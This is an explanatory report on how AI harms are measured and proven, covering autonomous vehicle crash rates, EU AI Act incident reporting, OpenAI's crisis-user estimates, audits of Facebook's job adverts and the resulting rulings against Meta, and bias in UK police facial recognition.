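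Public databases of AI incidents include the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Rao and colleagues report that each database has its own criteria, and that workshop participants thought incident monitoring depended too much on news coverage. If a database lists 100 incidents one year and 200 the next, AI may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or more journalists may be writing about it. The entries are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. They also capture sudden failures better than small harms to thousands of people, such as when a tutoring program teaches every pupil slightly less well.

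The NIST report draws on three workshops held in 2025 and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether a system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, its security, its legal compliance and its large-scale effects. Practitioners said all six lacked standards. They often had no correct answers against which to check a live system's output, and no agreed threshold for acting when performance declined. Monitoring was expensive, qualified staff were scarce, and companies had little incentive to publish incidents. How people interact with AI made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues think could mean that researchers have neglected it. The practitioners' complaints are opinions, so they show where monitoring is difficult but not how often it fails.

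### Thirty crashes or ten

Automated driving has better data than most uses of AI, because American companies must report crashes and the mile is an obvious unit of exposure. Suppose fleet A reports 30 crashes in 10 million miles, and fleet B reports 10 crashes in 1 million miles. Fleet A has three times as many crashes, but fleet B has 3.3 times as many per mile, a difference too large to put down to chance. Further details could change the comparison again:

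| What counts | Fleet A, per million miles | Fleet B, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes | 3.0 (30 in 10 million) | 10.0 (10 in 1 million) |
| City streets only | 5.0 (10 in 2 million) | 10.0 (10 in 1 million) |
| City streets, above the same damage threshold | 5.0 (10 in 2 million) | 4.0 (4 in 1 million) |
| City streets, with an injury | 1.0 (2 in 2 million) | 2.0 (2 in 1 million) |

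In this example, fleet A drove 8 million of its miles on freeways, where crashes are rarer. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) found that human drivers in five American urban areas had 1.7 to 2.8 times as many injury crashes per mile on other roads as on freeways. The rate also varied by city, and was nearly 3.5 times as high on Atlanta's freeways as on Phoenix's. On city streets alone, fleet B's rate is only twice fleet A's, and chance could easily explain the difference.

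The third row adjusts for differences in reporting rules. Fleet B reported every scrape, while fleet A reported only crashes above a damage threshold. With the same threshold for both, fleet B has the lower rate. The last row counts only injuries. Fleet B again looks worse, but four crashes are far too few to support a conclusion.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires named companies to report certain crashes if automation was in use within 30 seconds of impact. Until June 2025, companies had to report crashes involving fully automated vehicles even if the damage was trivial. NHTSA then introduced a damage threshold for less severe crashes, so a company's count could have fallen that summer without any improvement in its driving. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed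 data may report more crashes than one that learns of crashes from its customers. The order does not require companies to report their mileage.

### The evaluation contract

NHTSA collects these reports to find safety defects, and a single crash can reveal a defect no matter how many miles the vehicles have driven. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that problems arise when people use such data to rank systems. Even accurate records may not support a ranking, because ranking also requires assuming that the recorded event reflects safety, that each system had comparable opportunities to fail, that conditions were alike, and that each company recorded events equally well.

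California's disengagement reports show how these assumptions can fail. Companies testing automated cars there reported how often the automation was switched off or a test driver took over. A company that sought out difficult streets to improve its software could report more disengagements than one that stayed on easy roads. California's motor vehicle department said the reports were not meant for comparing companies. Studies that divide crashes by miles provide stronger evidence, but Lin and colleagues would still limit the conclusions of these studies to the places and conditions studied.

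They propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what must be true before operational data can support a comparison. The evaluator starts with the claim, then works out what evidence would support it. The contract has five parts, and the last column shows how each applies to the two fleets.

| Possible mismatch | What the contract must specify | Fleets A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The capability, and an outcome that represents it | Safe driving, represented by injury crashes |
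| Exposure | The opportunities for the outcome to occur | Miles driven without a human driver |
| Domain | The conditions that the claim covers | Streets in the same city |
| Capture | How events are detected, classified and released | One definition of injury, and equally complete records |
| Governance | Who has the data, who chooses the comparison and how independent they are | Both companies give their mileage to an outside analyst |

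Governance may be the hardest part to satisfy, because the company with the best data also has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues don't want to exclude companies, which may be the only ones able to do the analysis. They recommend open methods, replication by outsiders and controlled access to data. They also want developers to decide before deployment what to record, because mileage that nobody logged may be impossible to reconstruct.

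The contract lists principles but doesn't specify how close a match has to be. No two fleets drive the same streets at the same times, so a strict reader could use the contract to reject every comparison. It is more useful to calculate how much each mismatch could change the result.

### Waymo and human drivers

The strongest independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 company reports to NHTSA of crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates, incidents off public roads, trivial events and cases in which a person was driving left 736 crashes. Ignoring damage to the car's expensive sensors, they judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe"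 for 159 crashes, or 22%.

Only Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, had published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Its cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles without a human driver, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas were involved in 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Both rates exclude freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

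Whether Waymo's driverless cars appear safer than human drivers depends on which crashes are counted. The cars had 372 crashes in the cleaned data. Counting all of them gives 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% above the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the researchers considered definitely reportable puts Waymo 88% below it. For Waymo to merely equal human drivers, about 203 of its crashes would have to be reportable, which would mean the researchers wrongly excluded 139 of 308. That is unlikely, because across all companies only 16% of the crashes they judged not reportable showed any sign of police involvement.

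The mix of cities also has little effect on the result. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where it had only two crashes. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city gives an overall reduction of 67%, almost the same as before.

Other differences are harder to remove. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and the researchers couldn't adjust for this because they had no mileage figures by speed limit. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, but 31 of its 64 crashes involved an empty car, which had no occupants to injure. The study also provides little evidence about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but at the human rate it would have had only about one in 50 million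 miles. Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, calculate that showing even a 75% reduction in fatal freeway crashes would take 0.7 to 1.9 billion miles.

Waymo publishes its own comparison of its cars with human drivers, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for humans, and 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death against 0.21. To get the human injury rate, Waymo adjusts police figures for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

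These adjustments matter much more in some cities than in others. For Phoenix, Waymo's human benchmark is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.33 in the study by Teoh and colleagues. The correction for unreported crashes could explain the whole difference, since 1.33/0.68 is 1.96. For San Francisco, the two benchmarks are 6.71 and 1.27, and the same correction would raise the lower one only to 1.87. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. Waymo's reported rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is 90% below its own benchmark and 47% below Teoh and colleagues'. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but how much less often depends heavily on which drivers they are compared with.

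Researchers can't calculate crash rates for companies that keep their mileage secret. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares types of crash instead. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. This doesn't show that driverless cars have fewer such crashes per mile, because the share would also fall if other drivers hit them more often.

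Jang also found that towing is a poor measure of severity, because companies retrieve any car that can't resume driving itself, even after slight damage. Tow trucks took away only the automated vehicle in 791 of the reported crashes, and the other party's vehicle in 159. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to adopt the same crash and injury categories as other national databases and to require monthly mileage by location. They consider reading every description by hand unsustainable as fleets grow. Their own study was independent but had to rely on Waymo's count of its miles.

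### Monitoring duties in the AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to plan how they will monitor those systems after sale. Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page, these are incidents that a system "directly or indirectly" leads to. They include deaths and serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

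According to Jones Walker, a law firm, providers have two to 15 days to report an incident, depending on its type and severity. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting form in September 2025. The EU AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start of this duty. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the requirements for those systems, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

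Article 73 does not require a provider to state how many people its system affected. An authority that receives five reports about one hiring tool and one about another therefore cannot tell from those counts alone which tool has the higher rate of reported incidents. Data collected under Article 72 could supply the missing denominator if the provider's monitoring plan includes the number of decisions.

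Breaches of fundamental rights raise a further problem because often no single event reveals them. Suppose a bank uses an AI system that approves 60% of loan applications from men and 54% from equally creditworthy women. Out of 1,000 such women, it refuses 460. At the men's rate it would have refused 400, so about 60 women lost a loan because of the disparity. The bank's files may not show which 60, and the probability that any one refused woman is among them is only about 13%.

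The provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Showing a reasonable likelihood is easier than proving that the system caused a particular refusal. But the provider first judges whether the link is likely, while the bank holds the records of the loan decisions and may have let its staff overrule the system. Even if the provider finds the six-point gap, the bank may have a lawful justification for it.

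The provider could rerun the same applications with only the applicant's sex changed, which would show whether the system uses sex directly. This test would not detect a system that penalises career breaks. Detecting that requires comparing outcomes across many applicants, as in the bias audits in New York. A provider that waits for individual complaints may never find anything to report.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

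Often only the company that runs a chatbot can measure how common a problem is in its conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of a mental health crisis. The company wrote detailed descriptions of such conversations, had outside mental health experts review them, then estimated how often these conversations occur in real use. It also estimated how much a recent update had reduced responses that fell short of its own standards.

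| Sign | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages | Estimated fall in substandard responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% |

In a service with 800 million weekly users, even 0.15% is 1.2 million people. Adding the rows would count some people more than once, because one user can show several signs. The two figures for suicide are defined differently, since the share of users covers only explicit signs while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

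A weekly figure does not measure how many people are affected over a year. If 0.15% of users show suicidal intent in a given week, the annual share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to nearly 8%, if they are different people each week.

OpenAI warns that because suicidal intent is so rare in conversations, a detector that finds a useful share of the real cases will also flag some conversations by mistake. If its method catches 80% of users with suicidal intent and never flags anyone wrongly, a measured rate of 0.15% implies a true rate of 0.19%. If it catches the same share but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users, the true rate is only 0.06%. The announcement gives neither error rate, so readers can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

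OpenAI reports that psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 responses from ChatGPT models agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. This doesn't measure how accurately OpenAI identifies users in crisis. The agreement is also less impressive after correcting for chance. Cohen's kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if each clinician approved half of the responses, and between 0.09 and 0.28 if each approved 80%.

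Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT had caused a crisis. Someone who is already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because it is available at any hour. The conversation might make them worse, help them or have no effect, and it would count equally toward the 0.15% in each case. The 65% fall in substandard responses also does not show that fewer users came to harm, because it measures what the model wrote, not what happened to users afterward.

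Researchers would need a comparison group to estimate ChatGPT's effect on its users. OpenAI could release a new version to a randomly chosen half of users first, then compare how often people in each half later showed signs of a crisis. The comparison should include everyone assigned to each version, because a person who stops using ChatGPT may have recovered, switched to a competitor or died, and the company's logs would look the same. Finding out which happened would require follow-up surveys or, with consent, medical records. This experiment would measure the difference between the two versions, but measuring the effect of using ChatGPT at all would require a control group without access to it.

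## Outside tests as evidence before regulators and courts

People who cannot see a company's logs can still test its system by sending it inputs and recording the responses. Campaign groups, journalists and academics test employers, platforms and chatbots this way, and some of their results have become evidence in legal cases. A regulator or judge given such a result has to decide whether it answers the legal question, what else could have caused it, and which side has to explain it.

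### Four designs

In a *paired application* test, an investigator sends an employer two applications that differ in one characteristic. A single pair can be enough to start a case. After iTutorGroup, which hired tutors online, rejected an applicant, the applicant reapplied with a more recent date of birth and no other change, and got an interview. The EEOC sued, alleging that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists the case among successful challenges to algorithms.

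A fixed age limit gives the same result every time, but a milder preference shows up only over many pairs of applications. Suppose an investigator sends an employer 500 pairs of identical CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. The employer invites both applicants in 60 pairs, neither in 380, only the man in 40 and only the woman in 20. Because each pair shares a CV, the test for bias uses only the 60 pairs in which one applicant was invited and the other wasn't. If the name had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur only about once in 100 such tests, so this is good evidence that the name affected the decisions. A test that ignored the pairing would find no significant difference between the overall invitation rates of 20% for men and 16% for women (p = 0.10). Neither test shows whether software or a recruiter preferred the men.

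Researchers can also open *test accounts* on a platform, give them different ages or interests, and compare what each account sees. They control everything the platform learns about the accounts, so they can trace a difference to the characteristic they changed. But invented users may not behave like real ones, and platforms generally forbid fake accounts.

A researcher who *buys adverts* reaches real users and gets the same statistics as any other advertiser. These statistics are totals, so they can show that an advert went mostly to men but not why a particular woman did not see it. With *scripted questions*, the researcher asks a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and checks the answers. This gives an error rate for those questions, on those dates, through one interface.

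### Job adverts on Facebook

In 2021 the campaign group Global Witness bought four adverts to find out who sees job vacancies on Facebook. The adverts were for nursery nurses, pilots, mechanics and psychologists, and each linked to a real vacancy. According to The Independent's *Facebook accused of allowing sexist job advertising by campaign group* (2021), the group's only instruction was that adults in the UK should see them. Global Witness reported that women made up 95% of the people who saw the nursery nurse advert and 77% of those who saw the psychologist advert, while men made up 75% of those who saw the pilot advert.

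The group repeated the test in other countries in 2022 and 2023. In France, women made up 93% of the audience for a preschool teacher advert and 6% of the audience for a mechanic advert. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, across the countries tested, men made up 90.9% of the audience for stereotypically male jobs and women 78.6% of the audience for stereotypically female ones. The data came from Ad Manager, the tool Facebook uses to report results to customers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*. It would therefore have been hard for Meta, Facebook's owner, to dismiss the figures as made up by a campaign group.

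Chance cannot explain the French result. Even if only 200 people had seen each advert, the margins of error would be below four percentage points. The mix of men and women on Facebook cannot explain it either, because both adverts were open to the same users. The advertiser did not target one sex. Meta had told CNN that it does not let advertisers target job adverts by gender, but that rule could not prevent a disparity that arose after the advertiser left Facebook to choose who saw the adverts.

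Several causes inside the system remain possible, and an outsider who sees only totals can't tell them apart. The algorithm may use gender directly, or infer it from users' behaviour. It may predict that men click on mechanic adverts more often. Advertisers also compete for users' attention, and if it costs more to show adverts to women, an advert with a fixed budget will reach more men.

MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) describes how researchers in the United States paired adverts for jobs with nearly the same requirements, such as delivering pizza and delivering groceries. This ruled out differences in qualifications as the explanation for the remaining gap between men and women in who saw the adverts. Users' own interests could still explain it if women had clicked more often on adverts from grocery services.

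### Two decisions against Meta

Global Witness and its partners complained to equality bodies in the Netherlands and France in 2023. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights gave its opinion on 18 February 2025. Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, a summary by the claimants' lawyers, reports that the Institute considered showing job adverts to users a service under Dutch equality law, so Meta's Irish subsidiary must not discriminate in providing it. The Institute found that the test results were enough to establish a presumption of indirect discrimination, which the company had not rebutted.

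That reasoning rests on the burden-of-proof rule in EU equality law. Claimants must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the other side must then prove that it did not discriminate. The Dutch institute could therefore decide the case without fully establishing the cause inside the algorithm. Meta had acknowledged that gender could be one of the algorithm's inputs and had not refuted that this could promote stereotypes. The institute added that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it, and that Meta had not shown it did so.

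France's equality regulator, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found indirect discrimination based on sex and recommended that Meta make its delivery of job adverts non-discriminatory, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. Neither body issued a binding order. Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (CNN, 2025) reports that a Dutch court would have to consider the institute's findings if the case went further.

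Meta rejected the French decision. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that the company had argued that its algorithm looks for the people most interested in an advert, as a sports brand would choose a sports magazine over a gardening one. The argument has some merit, since an employer who pays for views wants to reach likely applicants. But anyone can pick up a sports magazine, while a woman on Facebook doesn't know which vacancies the platform has withheld from her.

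Meta also disputes the comparison group. If half of French users are women, a man was about 16 times as likely as a woman to see the mechanic advert, an impact ratio of 0.06. If the right comparison is instead people interested in mechanics' jobs, and 10% of them are women, the ratio is 0.57, which is far less extreme but still a large disparity. Meta holds the data on interest, so it is better placed than Global Witness to make this calculation. But clicks are a doubtful measure of interest if Facebook has been showing women fewer such adverts for years.

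Global Witness chose jobs with strong gender stereotypes, so its percentages don't describe the average job advert. That would matter for a claim about Facebook as a whole, but indirect discrimination requires only a practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. An equality body can find such a practice without knowing how many women missed a job because of it. A woman seeking compensation would probably have to prove much more about her own case.

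### What applicants can prove without data

Individual job applicants rarely have evidence as good as Global Witness's. *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment* (Parviainen, 2024) examines two major obstacles to claims of direct discrimination, one of which is the difficulty applicants have in meeting the burden of proof. The burden shifts only after the applicant has established facts that suggest discrimination, and a rejection email alone doesn't establish them.

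The European Court of Justice has eased the problem in two older cases. In *Danfoss* (1989), women at a Danish company earned less than men on average, under a pay system that employees could not understand. The court held that the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, but that a refusal to give any information could count towards a presumption of discrimination. Secrecy can therefore weaken an employer's case, although a court still needs some other fact as well.

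American plaintiffs bear more of the burden of proof, because in a disparate-impact case they must first show that a particular practice caused the disparity. Purchased adverts, which researchers and civil rights groups have used for years, may also help them show this. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center's *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) alleged that Meta steered adverts for higher education by race, in violation of District of Columbia law.

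### When failing to test is unlawful

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people in a crowd with a watchlist. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three grounds, although no one had measured any bias in the system. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, and the force's data protection assessment was deficient. The force had also breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to give proper consideration to eliminating discrimination.

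The force breached its duty because it had never tried to establish, directly or through independent verification, whether the software had an unacceptable racial or sex bias. The manufacturer kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges thought this understandable but held that it did not relieve the force of its duty. They also did not accept that having an officer check each match was enough. The court found only that the police had not checked for bias, though Napolitano cites the judgment in a list of systems that have displayed it.

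Bridges did not need an impact ratio, because he relied on a duty to inquire. That duty binds only public bodies, so a private employer in Britain can't breach it by leaving its hiring software untested. The Dutch institute's duty to monitor comes close to applying the same idea to a private company.

### Bias in the Police National Database

British police have since had their facial recognition software tested several times by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. In 2023 its scientist Tony Mansfield told Members of Parliament that the Metropolitan Police's system began to show bias against Black people at low thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*. The threshold is how similar two faces must be before the software reports a match, and lowering it produces more false matches. Mansfield believed the police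 did not use thresholds that low.

The National Physical Laboratory (2025) then evaluated the software that police use to search the Police National Database for a suspect after a crime. The software, made by Cognitec, compares a picture from, say, a security camera with about 19 million photographs of people taken in custody. Police run about 25,000 searches a month. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that when the right person was in the database, the software returned a match in over 99% of searches. It also says that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results, but it gives no figures by group.

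According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the software's false-positive rate at a lower threshold setting was 0.04% for White people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. At that rate, in 1,000 searches for Black women who were not in the database being searched, the software would give the police at least one wrong person about 99 times.

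The 5.5% average depends on who was in the test. Rates of 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women average 5.5% only if slightly more than half of the Black test subjects were women. If 85% of the Black people whom police search for are men, the average in use would be about 1.8%, though the rate for Black women would still be 9.9%. The lower average is still 45 times the rate for White people in the test, but a lawyer who multiplied 5.5% by the number of searches would overstate the number of errors about threefold.

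The police had already tried to address the bias by changing the threshold, then reversed the change. Documents obtained by the Guardian and Liberty Investigates, a journalism unit, showed that officials had known of the bias for over a year and that forces had successfully lobbied against the change because it produced fewer potential suspects (Liberty Investigates, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*). The police lead for the database, quoted by DESIblitz, said the return to the original threshold had not been "taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from dangerous people. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data protection regulator, said it was disappointing that nobody had told the office about the bias earlier.

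*Bridges* does not settle whether that choice was lawful, because the police had by then tested the software and the duty to consider discrimination does not set a threshold. But a force that knows about a disparity has more to explain than one that has never tested for one. The Home Office's explanation was that a trained operator and an investigator both check every match, and that officers treat a match as a lead and never as proof.

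In November 2026 a police inspectorate reported on how well those checks work. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian, reports that some investigators did not know that matches were only leads, and some did not look for enough other evidence before acting. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on a match. Some users searched with pictures that were blurred or showed several people, for which the 99% figure may not hold. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

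Error rates are hard to apply to individual cases, as the wrongful arrest of Alvi Choudhury shows. Thames Valley Police told him that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. The force still denied racial profiling, because officers had compared the pictures themselves. Nobody is responsible for the result if a human check can excuse the software even when the check fails to catch the software's mistake.

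The Home Office has bought a replacement that it says the police can run at settings without significant differences between groups. On 4 November 2026 it announced new legislation and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*. The laboratory separately tested a live system, Corsight's Apollo 4, and considered thresholds of 50, 55 and 63. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that differences between groups were not statistically significant at 55 and 63, but does not report this for 50. Thresholds will therefore matter under any law, and a force that cites this test as evidence of fairness must also show which threshold its officers use.

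### Was the tested chatbot the one people use?

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on questions about how to vote. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported that 14% of the chatbots' answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for OpenAI's ChatGPT.

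Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. Programmers use this interface to build their own products, and it may lack the instructions, web searches or links to official sources that the consumer website can add. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, so the October figure may no longer describe that product.

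A tester could settle such a dispute by putting the same questions to both interfaces on the same days and publishing the results separately. The tester would also need to define "comparable" numerically. With an error rate of about one in three, asking 170 questions through each interface gives a margin of error of ten percentage points on the difference between the two error rates.

The relevant interface depends on the claim. A consumer agency investigating what Anthropic told voters would need answers from the website. If a local newspaper had built a voting guide on the developer interface, the test of that interface would be closer to what its readers saw, though the newspaper might have added its own safeguards.

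### Who pays the tester

Companies often discount a campaign group's results because the group wants to find a fault. Auditors have the opposite incentive if the company they examine pays them, as employers and vendors do under New York City's hiring law. An auditor who reports faults may lose the client to a more lenient auditor.

The best evidence on this comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Ordinarily each plant chose and paid its auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant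 met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

Random assignment of auditors and payment from a central fund may improve AI audits less than pollution audits, because a second auditor can repeat a smoke measurement more easily than a judgement about which groups to compare. These changes would still remove the most obvious conflict of interest. But companies could no longer choose an auditor who knows their kind of system, and a small pool of qualified auditors would make assignment harder.

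The results of an independent test may not be published. The laboratory that tested the police database reported a damaging result even though the Home Office had commissioned the test and bought the software. The ICO learned of the result late because those who received it had not passed it on. A contract could prevent such a delay by setting a publication date before the test begins.

### Access for researchers

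Outsiders can often detect a disparity, but they usually need a company's data to explain it. The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers the right to request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, such as effects on fundamental rights. Applications opened in October 2025. A national regulator checks that the researchers belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. A researcher could use this right to study Facebook's job adverts, but not an employer's hiring software, and the AI Act creates no equivalent right.

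Companies can withdraw access when they dislike the research. In 2021 Facebook cited its privacy obligations to the Federal Trade Commission when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political adverts from volunteers' browsers. Sam Levine, then at the commission, replied that those obligations did not rule out exceptions for good-faith research.

Privacy is nevertheless a serious objection to wider access. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica got the data it used for political campaigns from an academic's app, which had collected information on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never installed it. Companies also fear that competitors will learn their trade secrets, and that fraudsters who know how a detection system works will evade it. Preparing data also costs money, which is a greater burden for a small vendor than for Meta.

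The argument for giving outsiders access to AI systems is that otherwise nobody might check their effects. Napolitano points out that the draft European standard on bias requires tests of a system's data and output but only recommends testing its real-world outcomes. Access also seems to help people who challenge decisions about themselves. *Beyond Explanation* reports that Uber and Ola drivers in the Netherlands obtained data under EU data protection law and succeeded, while Uber drivers elsewhere who had no access lost when a court sent them to arbitration. These examples don't prove that access decided the cases, because the drivers were also covered by different laws.

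Most of the objections concern copies of raw data, which many studies don't need. Meta could run a researcher's analysis on its own servers and release only the totals, and a regulator could check that Meta ran the code unchanged. To test the sports-magazine defence, for example, a researcher would need to know how often men and women with similar past clicks saw the mechanic advert, but not who they were.
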